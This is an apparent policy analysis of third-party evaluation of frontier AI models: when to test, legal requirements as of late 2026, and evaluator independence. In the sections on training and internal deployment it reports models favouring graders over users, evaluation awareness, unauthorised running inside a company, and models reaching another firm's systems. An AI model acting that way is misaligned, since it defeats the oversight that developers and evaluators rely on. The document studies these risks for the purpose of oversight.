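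The list may also be incomplete, and no scoring method can rank a failure that nobody has thought of. Shebl and colleagues had two teams in English hospitals analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The numbers are small, and staff don't report every incident.

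Teams also disagree about how high a product must be before they act on it. In Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues' *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025), two studies that used the same scoring scheme set their cut-offs at 75 and 300. Several others added a rule based on severity alone, such as addressing any failure with a severity score above 8, whatever its product. AI developers could similarly test every capability that could contribute to mass deaths thoroughly, and use the ranking only to order the rest. In the invented example, biology would then be tested whether its likelihood was 3 or 2.

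An outside evaluator should also question the scores because a lower score can save the developer weeks of testing before a release. The evaluator can ask each scorer for a written reason, then recalculate the ranking with each score one point higher and one point lower. If the choice of tests changes, the ranking is too sensitive to small scoring changes to justify leaving a test out.

### What to ask for and what to redo

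The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. The division of work below is a practical suggestion based on the five stages from Raji and colleagues, who say only that internal audits produce material that third parties can use.

| Stage | Ask the developer for | Do again independently |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Expected uses, the dangerous capabilities considered, and the safety policy in force at the time | The list of ways the model could cause serious harm |
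| Mapping | Individual risk scores with reasons, and a description of the whole system, including safeguards | The scores for the most severe risks |
| Artifact collection | Records of training, checkpoints and all earlier tests, including abandoned ones | A spot check of summaries against the raw records |
| Testing | Exact prompts, harness, budgets, scoring rules and transcripts | The tests on which the decision depends, with new tasks and a separate harness |
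| Reflection | The argument for release, any internal objections, and planned repairs | The reasoning from results to conclusion, and tests of the repaired system |

The evaluator should write its own list of harms before reading the developer's, because the developer's list is hard to forget once seen. Comparing the two afterwards will show what each side missed. For most records, a spot check is enough. The evaluator cannot retrain the model to confirm its training history, but it can pick a few figures from a summary and ask to see the logs behind them.

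The evaluator should also ask what the company decided not to examine. Raji and colleagues explicitly leave aside the question of which systems to audit, and a hospital study shows how many topics can be dropped at that stage. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight. Seven others lapsed because the participants had no time, and three because the person in charge of the unit or process thought the analysis unnecessary. A developer's file could likewise look complete but contain nothing about a risk that a busy manager set aside.

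The Frontier Model Forum notes that an outsider trying to reproduce a test result may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure. Since rerunning a test cannot expose flaws in its design, an evaluator with little time would usually learn more from a new test of the same ability. If the two results disagree, the developer's prompts and transcripts can help explain why.

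Sometimes the developer provides only its finished argument, as Anthropic did for Jurkovic and colleagues. The evaluator can then do some of the work in the last row of the table but almost none in the other rows, and should tell readers about this limit.

### Shared interests, and the power to stop a launch

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the company whose product they are auditing, which makes an independent view difficult. They warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Internal audits have helped to control risk in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, but Raji and colleagues note that companies there also face other required checks. Their framework also lacks a standard for how good a result must be, which they leave for others to develop. If a classifier works less well for one group than for another, engineers will still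 want to know how small the difference must become.

The 2020 case for internal audits rests largely on timing. An outside audit of a product already on sale may come after the product has hurt people, whereas an internal audit can lead the company to change or abandon the product before launch. This argument is weaker now because outsiders test some models before release. But an evaluator who finds a danger can usually only report it, and the company still decides what to do. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An outside evaluator such as METR could have recommended that pause but had no power to order it.

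The internal auditors in the framework have no such power either. They can report to the company's leaders and help write the repair plan, but the leaders may overrule them. An outside evaluator who can see the auditors' original recommendations can at least check whether the leaders did so.

Insiders can also find failures that no test of the finished product would reveal. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, over a period Constantin puts at 11 months. Outsiders attacking the filters on the public product would not have found this gap.

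### How the 2026 risk reports compare

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to the summary at the end of the 2020 framework than to the design history file behind it. Its chapter on misaligned models presents an argument with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that Anthropic has thought of the relevant threats. The chapter then lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. This structure helps outside reviewers, who can ask for the evidence behind each claim. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it is not an independent check, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment concerns Claude's own family of models.

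The standard used in internal audits has also changed, from the ethical principles that Raji and colleagues used to the capability thresholds that frontier developers use, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically test whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, whether their precautions are good enough. A threshold is easier to test against than a word like "fairness", but the company still sets it and can change it.

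Anthropic brought three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, into force within ten weeks in 2026: version 3.2 on 29 April, version 3.3 on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. The August report lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A statement that a model is below a threshold means little unless the reader knows which version applied and whether the model would have crossed the earlier threshold. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show its changes, some of which may correct badly drawn thresholds. Outside evaluators may also dispute how a developer interprets its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought they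 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The 2020 framework is hardest to apply at the scoping stage. A photo booth has one intended use, whereas people use a frontier model for almost anything that involves text or a computer. Scoping for such a model has to include foreseeable misuse, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. It also finds that developers publish model cards and system cards inconsistently. An outside evaluator may therefore have to do much of the scoping itself.

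Raji and colleagues also expected harm to begin at launch, so they assumed that a company could finish its audit before the product affected anyone. But a frontier developer may use a model to work on its own code and research long before the public can use it, and for such a model an audit that finishes just before public launch comes too late. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased model, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic staff were already using heavily. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of one kind of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. The August report covers some unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before internal deployment.

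## When outside evaluation should happen, and when the law requires it

The best time for an outside capability evaluation depends on what evaluators can learn and which decisions the developer can still change. Early in training, the developer can change almost anything, but testing an unfinished model reveals less about the final product. After release, evaluators can learn much more, but it may be too late to prevent harm.

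### During training

Developers save checkpoints throughout training. An outside evaluator who tests these checkpoints may discover a dangerous ability while the developer still has time to protect the weights better, build safeguards, limit how staff use the model or stop the run.

A series of checkpoints also shows how a model changed, which the last checkpoint alone can't show. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions a finding from joint work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. This is a tendency rather than a capability, but evaluators could track scores for hacking or biology across checkpoints in the same way.

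One objection to testing early checkpoints is that a model partway through training may not yet follow instructions or use tools reliably, so it can fail a long task for reasons that later training removes. Its score may also rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints. A failure is therefore weak evidence about the finished model, but a success is more informative because training a model to refuse a request usually leaves the underlying ability in place. Evaluators can use an early test to warn of a dangerous capability, but they shouldn't use it to rule one out in the finished model.

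Even as an alarm, a noisy test can cause trouble if evaluators repeat it often. Suppose that it wrongly flags a harmless checkpoint 5% of the time. Over ten checkpoints, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the evaluators rerun the test after each alarm and act only when both results agree, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 2.5%. But if a single test detects a real ability 80% of the time, requiring two positive results means detecting it only 64% of the time at any given checkpoint. False alarms still matter, because a developer that has had several may well take the next one less seriously. The figures here are invented for illustration.

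The other objection is cost, though computing may be the smaller part of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range was $168 a run, so 12 runs at each of ten checkpoints would cost roughly $20,000. Staff time is harder to find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a company needs experienced people to set up secure access, and that longer evaluations tie up the employees who oversee them. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can. It replies that an outside group can spread specialist work on scheming across several developers, though only if several of them give it access.

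These objections are good reasons not to give every checkpoint a full evaluation, but weaker reasons to delay all testing until the last one. Evaluators could run cheap automated tests at most checkpoints and bring in specialists when the results change sharply.

### Internal deployment

Once a developer's staff start using a model, outside evaluators can test it with the tools and permissions it has inside the company, which may be broader than any customer's. The developer can still withdraw those permissions, improve its monitoring or keep the model away from sensitive research.

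In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing only the final checkpoint is too late, because some of the worst risks of losing control of a model may arise during internal deployment, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, start running without authorisation inside the company or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo also argued that many risks depend on the model and, just as much, on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

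Its remaining point was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. As Apollo Research (2026) explained in May, a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless to evaluators but behave differently in use. The September essay's main example was an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI models reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing.

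Apollo is right that a test at release cannot prevent something that happened months earlier, but running the same test earlier would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator testing an early checkpoint remotely still couldn't see the company's monitors, and the model might still recognise the test. A capability evaluation can show that a model is able to break out of a restricted environment, but not whether a particular company's restrictions would contain it or whether anyone would notice if they failed. To find that out, outsiders need to examine the company's internal systems, which is the purpose of the embedded assessments that began in 2026.

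Apollo also had an interest in the outcome, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument. But later events have mostly supported the argument. Testing the final checkpoint is still necessary because that is the version the public will use.

### The weeks before release

Most outside capability evaluations have taken place shortly before a model's release. The model is nearly finished, and the developer can give evaluators a version without refusals or filters. A bad result can still lead the company to delay the release, restrict who gets the model or strengthen its safeguards. Retraining is much less likely this late.

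The biggest weakness is lack of time. Evaluators typically get only days, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

As models take on longer tasks, evaluators can fit fewer successive attempts into a few days. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, enough time for six successive runs at that model's median of 15.4 hours, but only two at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours. Running many attempts in parallel gives a better estimate of the success rate, but good elicitation also depends on seeing why an attempt failed, fixing the harness and trying again, which has to happen in sequence. A low score from a short evaluation is therefore least trustworthy for models that can work for days at a time.

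Evaluators may also miss changes the developer makes after testing ends. If training continues, the developer should tell the evaluators and let them repeat a few tests on the release version.

### After release

Once a model is public, anyone can test it, and evaluators can study how people use it. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that testers who have only the commercial product face safeguards that hide the model's full ability and usage limits that may prevent them from collecting enough runs. Evaluators therefore still need special access after release.

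A model's abilities can also grow after release even if its weights stay the same. The AI Security Institute's examples include connecting a model to web search or other software, giving it a longer context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and letting customers fine-tune it. Other companies may also publish research or software that improves the model's performance. A score that was accurate before launch can therefore become an underestimate.

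After release, a developer that runs a model only on its own servers can still tighten its filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. Testing an open-weight model can therefore help prevent misuse only if it happens before release.

### What should trigger an evaluation

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outsiders assess a company continuously and investigate further after a serious incident or material change. Where continuous assessment isn't feasible yet, it accepts periodic reviews, with extra ones after such events, but only as an interim measure. Few organisations can assess several companies continuously, so most evaluators will need to agree with the developer on what should trigger a new test.

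The rules below are practical suggestions. They draw on those recommendations, the AI Security Institute's examples and the Frontier Model Forum's view that outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a capability threshold, or when the developer introduces a new kind of safeguard.

| Trigger | When it applies | What outsiders should test |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Internal results or the trend across earlier models put the new model within an agreed margin of a threshold | That ability, in depth and with their own tasks |
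| Jump in capability | A checkpoint beats the previous best model on general benchmarks | All the main dangerous abilities, quickly at first |
| New tool or harness | The developer adds tools or fine-tuning, or someone publishes better agent software | Tasks that the model failed before |
| Serious incident | A model gets past a control or causes harm, in testing or in use | The ability involved and the control that failed |
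| Fixed interval | Three months have passed with no other trigger | A small standard set, for comparison with last time |

The developer will usually know about these events before anyone else, and a new evaluation may delay its plans. The agreement should therefore define each trigger in advance, with numbers where possible, and require the developer to report it promptly. The evaluator should also be able to call for a test itself, because two groups can look at the same models and disagree about how close they are to danger, as METR and Anthropic did over an early-warning threshold. One option that Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe is an unannounced assessment at a time the evaluator chooses.

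General benchmarks can also miss a jump in one narrow but dangerous skill. Testing at a fixed interval is meant to catch changes that the other triggers miss. If such a change is equally likely at any time, it will go untested for half the interval on average, which is six months with annual tests and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

### Legal duties and voluntary pledges in December 2026

Of the main laws, codes and pledges on frontier AI, only the European Union's code clearly requires outsiders to evaluate the model itself.

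| Instrument | Legal force | What it requires of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary to sign | Evaluation of the model, with two exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | An annual audit of compliance |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Nothing, but developers must disclose their use of third parties |
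| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Nothing, but developers must disclose their use of third parties |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge | An assessment of the company's internal controls |

Developers can sign the EU code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Appendix 3.5 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the company's own evaluations.

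A signatory may go without outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. It may also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable but leave room for abuse. The similar-model exception spares evaluators from repeating their work after every small update. However, the developer makes the initial comparison, and a new tool can make an apparently similar model more dangerous. The other exception may matter more if several companies want the same few specialists in the same month. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without settling what that means in practice.

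Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

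From 1 January 2028, § 10(a)(5) requires such a developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its precautions. The developer must also state in each new model's transparency report how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the act does not delay the start of that duty. A company that uses outside evaluators very little could meet both duties by saying so.

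The annual audit in § 10(d) begins on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with § 10, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

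This audit checks compliance and doesn't require the auditor to run any capability tests. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audit holds a company to its own published standards. If a company's framework commits it to an outside biology test before every major release, an auditor can check the dates and report a release that went ahead without one. A vague framework gives the auditor much less to check. Anthropic's current policy provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for independent evaluations "when available and feasible". Unless a company adopts firmer wording by 2028, an auditor may find it hard to show that the company broke such a commitment.

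The auditor will also have to work out which version of the framework applied to each decision, since a company may revise its framework several times in a year, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Under the act, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can give outside evaluators early access without triggering the duty to publish a transparency report. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. They must normally report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Neither the summary nor the incident report has to include outside testing.

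Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies of this size, so the published audit report may put more pressure on them than the fine.

**California and New York.** California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing a core template, to which Illinois added an audit requirement. Neither California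 nor New York requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator or auditor.

California's approach is to let companies design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence and give public bodies the means to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules, and concludes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Disclosure can show the state which companies rarely use outside evaluators, but someone would still have to do the missing tests.

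**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with four layers of checks. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent external assessor, and give oversight to an independent board committee. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the clause on external assessment, under which an outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

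Capability testing therefore remains the company's job, and the outside evaluator checks whether the company does it properly. A careful evaluator might run some new capability tests, but a company could argue that a review of its records was enough. The clause also doesn't specify how often assessments should happen or what should trigger one.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord has already had some influence, at least on how companies describe what they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements with embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

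**Proposals.** In July, DLA Piper (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress that would require large developers to hire independent verification organisations for audits. The federal government would license and oversee these organisations. DLA Piper also described a law passed in Virginia that requires state officials to study a similar system. If a federal audit rule passed, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state's own, provided the federal requirements for audits and incident reports were at least substantially equivalent.

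## Choosing evaluators and protecting their independence

Illinois's ban on financial ties between auditors and developers will not cover most outside evaluations of frontier models. These take place under private agreements, and the developer usually picks the evaluator.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator can refuse all payment from a developer and still need the developer's permission to publish, so it helps to ask six separate questions about independence: who selects the evaluator, who pays, who can end the arrangement, who owns equity, who controls the text of the report, and what personal ties exist.

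The choice of evaluator can bias results even when everyone is honest. Some groups try harder than others to find out what a model can do, and a developer that likes quick, uneventful evaluations will tend to end up with a group that tries less hard and may sincerely believe the low scores it gets.

Payment gives an evaluator a reason to keep the client happy, especially if one client provides much of its income. A fee that depends on the findings is worse than a fixed fee agreed in advance. Free computing power also counts as payment if the evaluator would otherwise have to buy it.

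Developers' power to withdraw access may threaten an evaluator's independence more than their money does. A group that exists to study unreleased models cannot do its work if developers stop inviting it. METR has evaluated some models without any company's involvement, but those models had downloadable weights, so nobody could withdraw its access.

Owning shares in the developer can compromise an evaluator's independence, because the shares gain value when a release goes well. This applies whether the shares belong to the organisation itself or to its staff or directors. It also applies, less directly, to the evaluator's donors if part of their wealth is in the developer's shares.

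A developer's control over the text of an evaluation can range from correcting facts to vetoing the whole report, and it can differ between reports by the same evaluator. Anthropic could veto or redact the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October 2026, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions. Four days later, METR published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2. METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the text.

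Personal ties are the hardest part of an evaluator's independence to check. Frontier AI is a small field, and people move between developers, evaluators and funders, so an evaluator may be judging the work of a friend, former colleague or possible future employer.

### A field experiment with factory auditors

The best experimental evidence on how to choose and pay evaluators comes from audits of industrial pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average,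 but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost up to about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
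- The auditor received a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

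Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant. The colleges' measurements put the figure at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant would look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the colleges' readings did.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from more honest firms signing up.

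About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from plants far above it.

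The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped, although they had not randomised its timing. They argue that a central fund alone would not be enough, because plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund have the same weakness if the developer still chooses the evaluator.

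### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in several important ways.

Random assignment does not require a large pool of evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and more wanted to take part than the experiment needed. By contrast, few organisations can test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, and those that can may know little about automated AI research. But if even two groups are qualified to run a test, an outside body can draw lots between them, and neither gains much by pleasing the developer. Where only one group has the necessary skills, random assignment is impossible, and the evaluator's independence depends more on the other safeguards.

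Checking an AI evaluator's work is also harder than checking a chimney measurement, which a second team should be able to roughly reproduce. Two competent teams can get very different scores from the same model because one built a better harness. If a fund paid AI evaluators for agreeing with each other, it would penalise a team that found an ability the other had missed. A second team could still read the first team's transcripts and rerun some of its tasks, but experts would have to interpret any differences.

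There are also far fewer evaluations to check. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a repeat measurement, the chance that at least one gets a second look is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If a second team re-examined 20% of reports, chosen at random, an AI evaluator that published four biased reports in a year would have a 59% chance of having at least one of them re-examined. To raise that chance to 89%, the second team would have to re-examine about 43% of reports.

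Gujarat also had a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the study, it cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on the results, but few evaluators of frontier models report to anyone with comparable power.

Finally, many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have invented their readings, and nothing similar has come to light among the main AI evaluators. Biased AI evaluators are more likely to stop testing early or word their findings mildly. The 80% figure therefore can't be used to predict how much reform would improve AI evaluations. But the experiment is good evidence that the same professionals can report differently when the client no longer chooses or pays them, and there is no obvious reason why AI evaluators would be an exception.

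### METR and its critics

METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations or its reviews of developers' risk assessments. It does accept access and free tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. During its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, it used the free tokens mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

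In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, named METR as an example, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. SE Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not do that job.

Gyges objects mainly to METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit.

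The second objection is about money. AI companies mainly sell tokens, and Gyges estimates that the free tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces METR's links to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly ended its direct tie to Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

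Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can dismiss METR at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

METR can fairly reply that it never claimed to be a supervisor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, and that its priority was to develop the science of evaluations. But this reply does not support Amodei's comparison with banking.

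A better reply is that METR has published things about Anthropic that a group mainly trying to please the company could have left out. In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that writing "roughly two" would have informed readers better. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it had earlier criticised the staff survey behind the February risk report.

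This record is evidence against a strong bias, but METR has not yet had to report a finding that threatened a major release, and outsiders cannot know how it would behave if it had to. In both of its reviews on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low.

The ties also matter less when readers can see more of the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra wants the evidence made public because safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgement. If METR could publish everything it saw, readers could test its conclusions and would have less reason to care about its ties. In November they had to take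 much of the argument on trust, which gives Gyges's objection more weight.

A staff of 35 can examine one important argument closely, but can't watch everything a company with thousands of employees does. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which gives it more money to grow. Whether this funding makes METR more independent of Anthropic depends partly on how its donors made their money.

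### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises more obvious problems. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist.

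Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic make it a second party rather than a third party. It was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies have a joint business group, which Anthropic announced along with plans involving about 30,000 Accenture staff.

The fee may threaten Accenture's independence less than its partnership with Anthropic, through which it sells Claude projects to its own clients. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but a harsh report might also damage the partnership. Faculty's managers may feel the loss of the contract more than their parent company would.

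In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic financially, but its large-scale use of Claude Code makes it harder to call operationally independent.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it disclosed the payment and that few other organisations could supply as many people. Accenture also knows how large companies use AI, which could help it find problems that a research group would miss. Pooled funding would remove the direct fee, but Anthropic would still have chosen the evaluator and the joint business would continue. To remove these conflicts, an outside body would have to assign evaluators and exclude any with substantial business ties to the developer.

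### Late disclosure at Epoch AI

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is an example of an evaluator disclosing its funding late. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, released the benchmark in November 2024 but did not reveal that OpenAI had paid for the work until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems.

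OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a set of solutions to check scores independently. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch admitted it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier.

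In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%. The earlier figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, probably with a stronger harness and more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. But Epoch published a score well below the one its funder had announced, so the funding did not stop it from reporting an inconvenient result.

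Keeping the arrangement secret did more visible damage than the funding itself. If Epoch had named its funder and described OpenAI's access in November, readers could have taken both into account when they first saw the o3 score. An evaluator should therefore refuse any contract that forbids it from naming its funders.

### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on the terms that embedded evaluators need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

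1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. Developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Developers should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company.
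3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be subject to a time limit, and should protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from hostile lawsuits, and funding that will continue after bad news.
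5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Several signatories work for evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which would benefit if developers accepted these terms. That is a reason to read the letter critically, but most of the conditions would also make evaluations more useful to the public.

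The first condition seems to rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic, since the two companies do a lot of other business together. METR's case is less clear. Developers don't own or pay it, but Anthropic's right to edit the summary on Mythos 5.2 fits poorly with full editorial control, even though METR approved the result.

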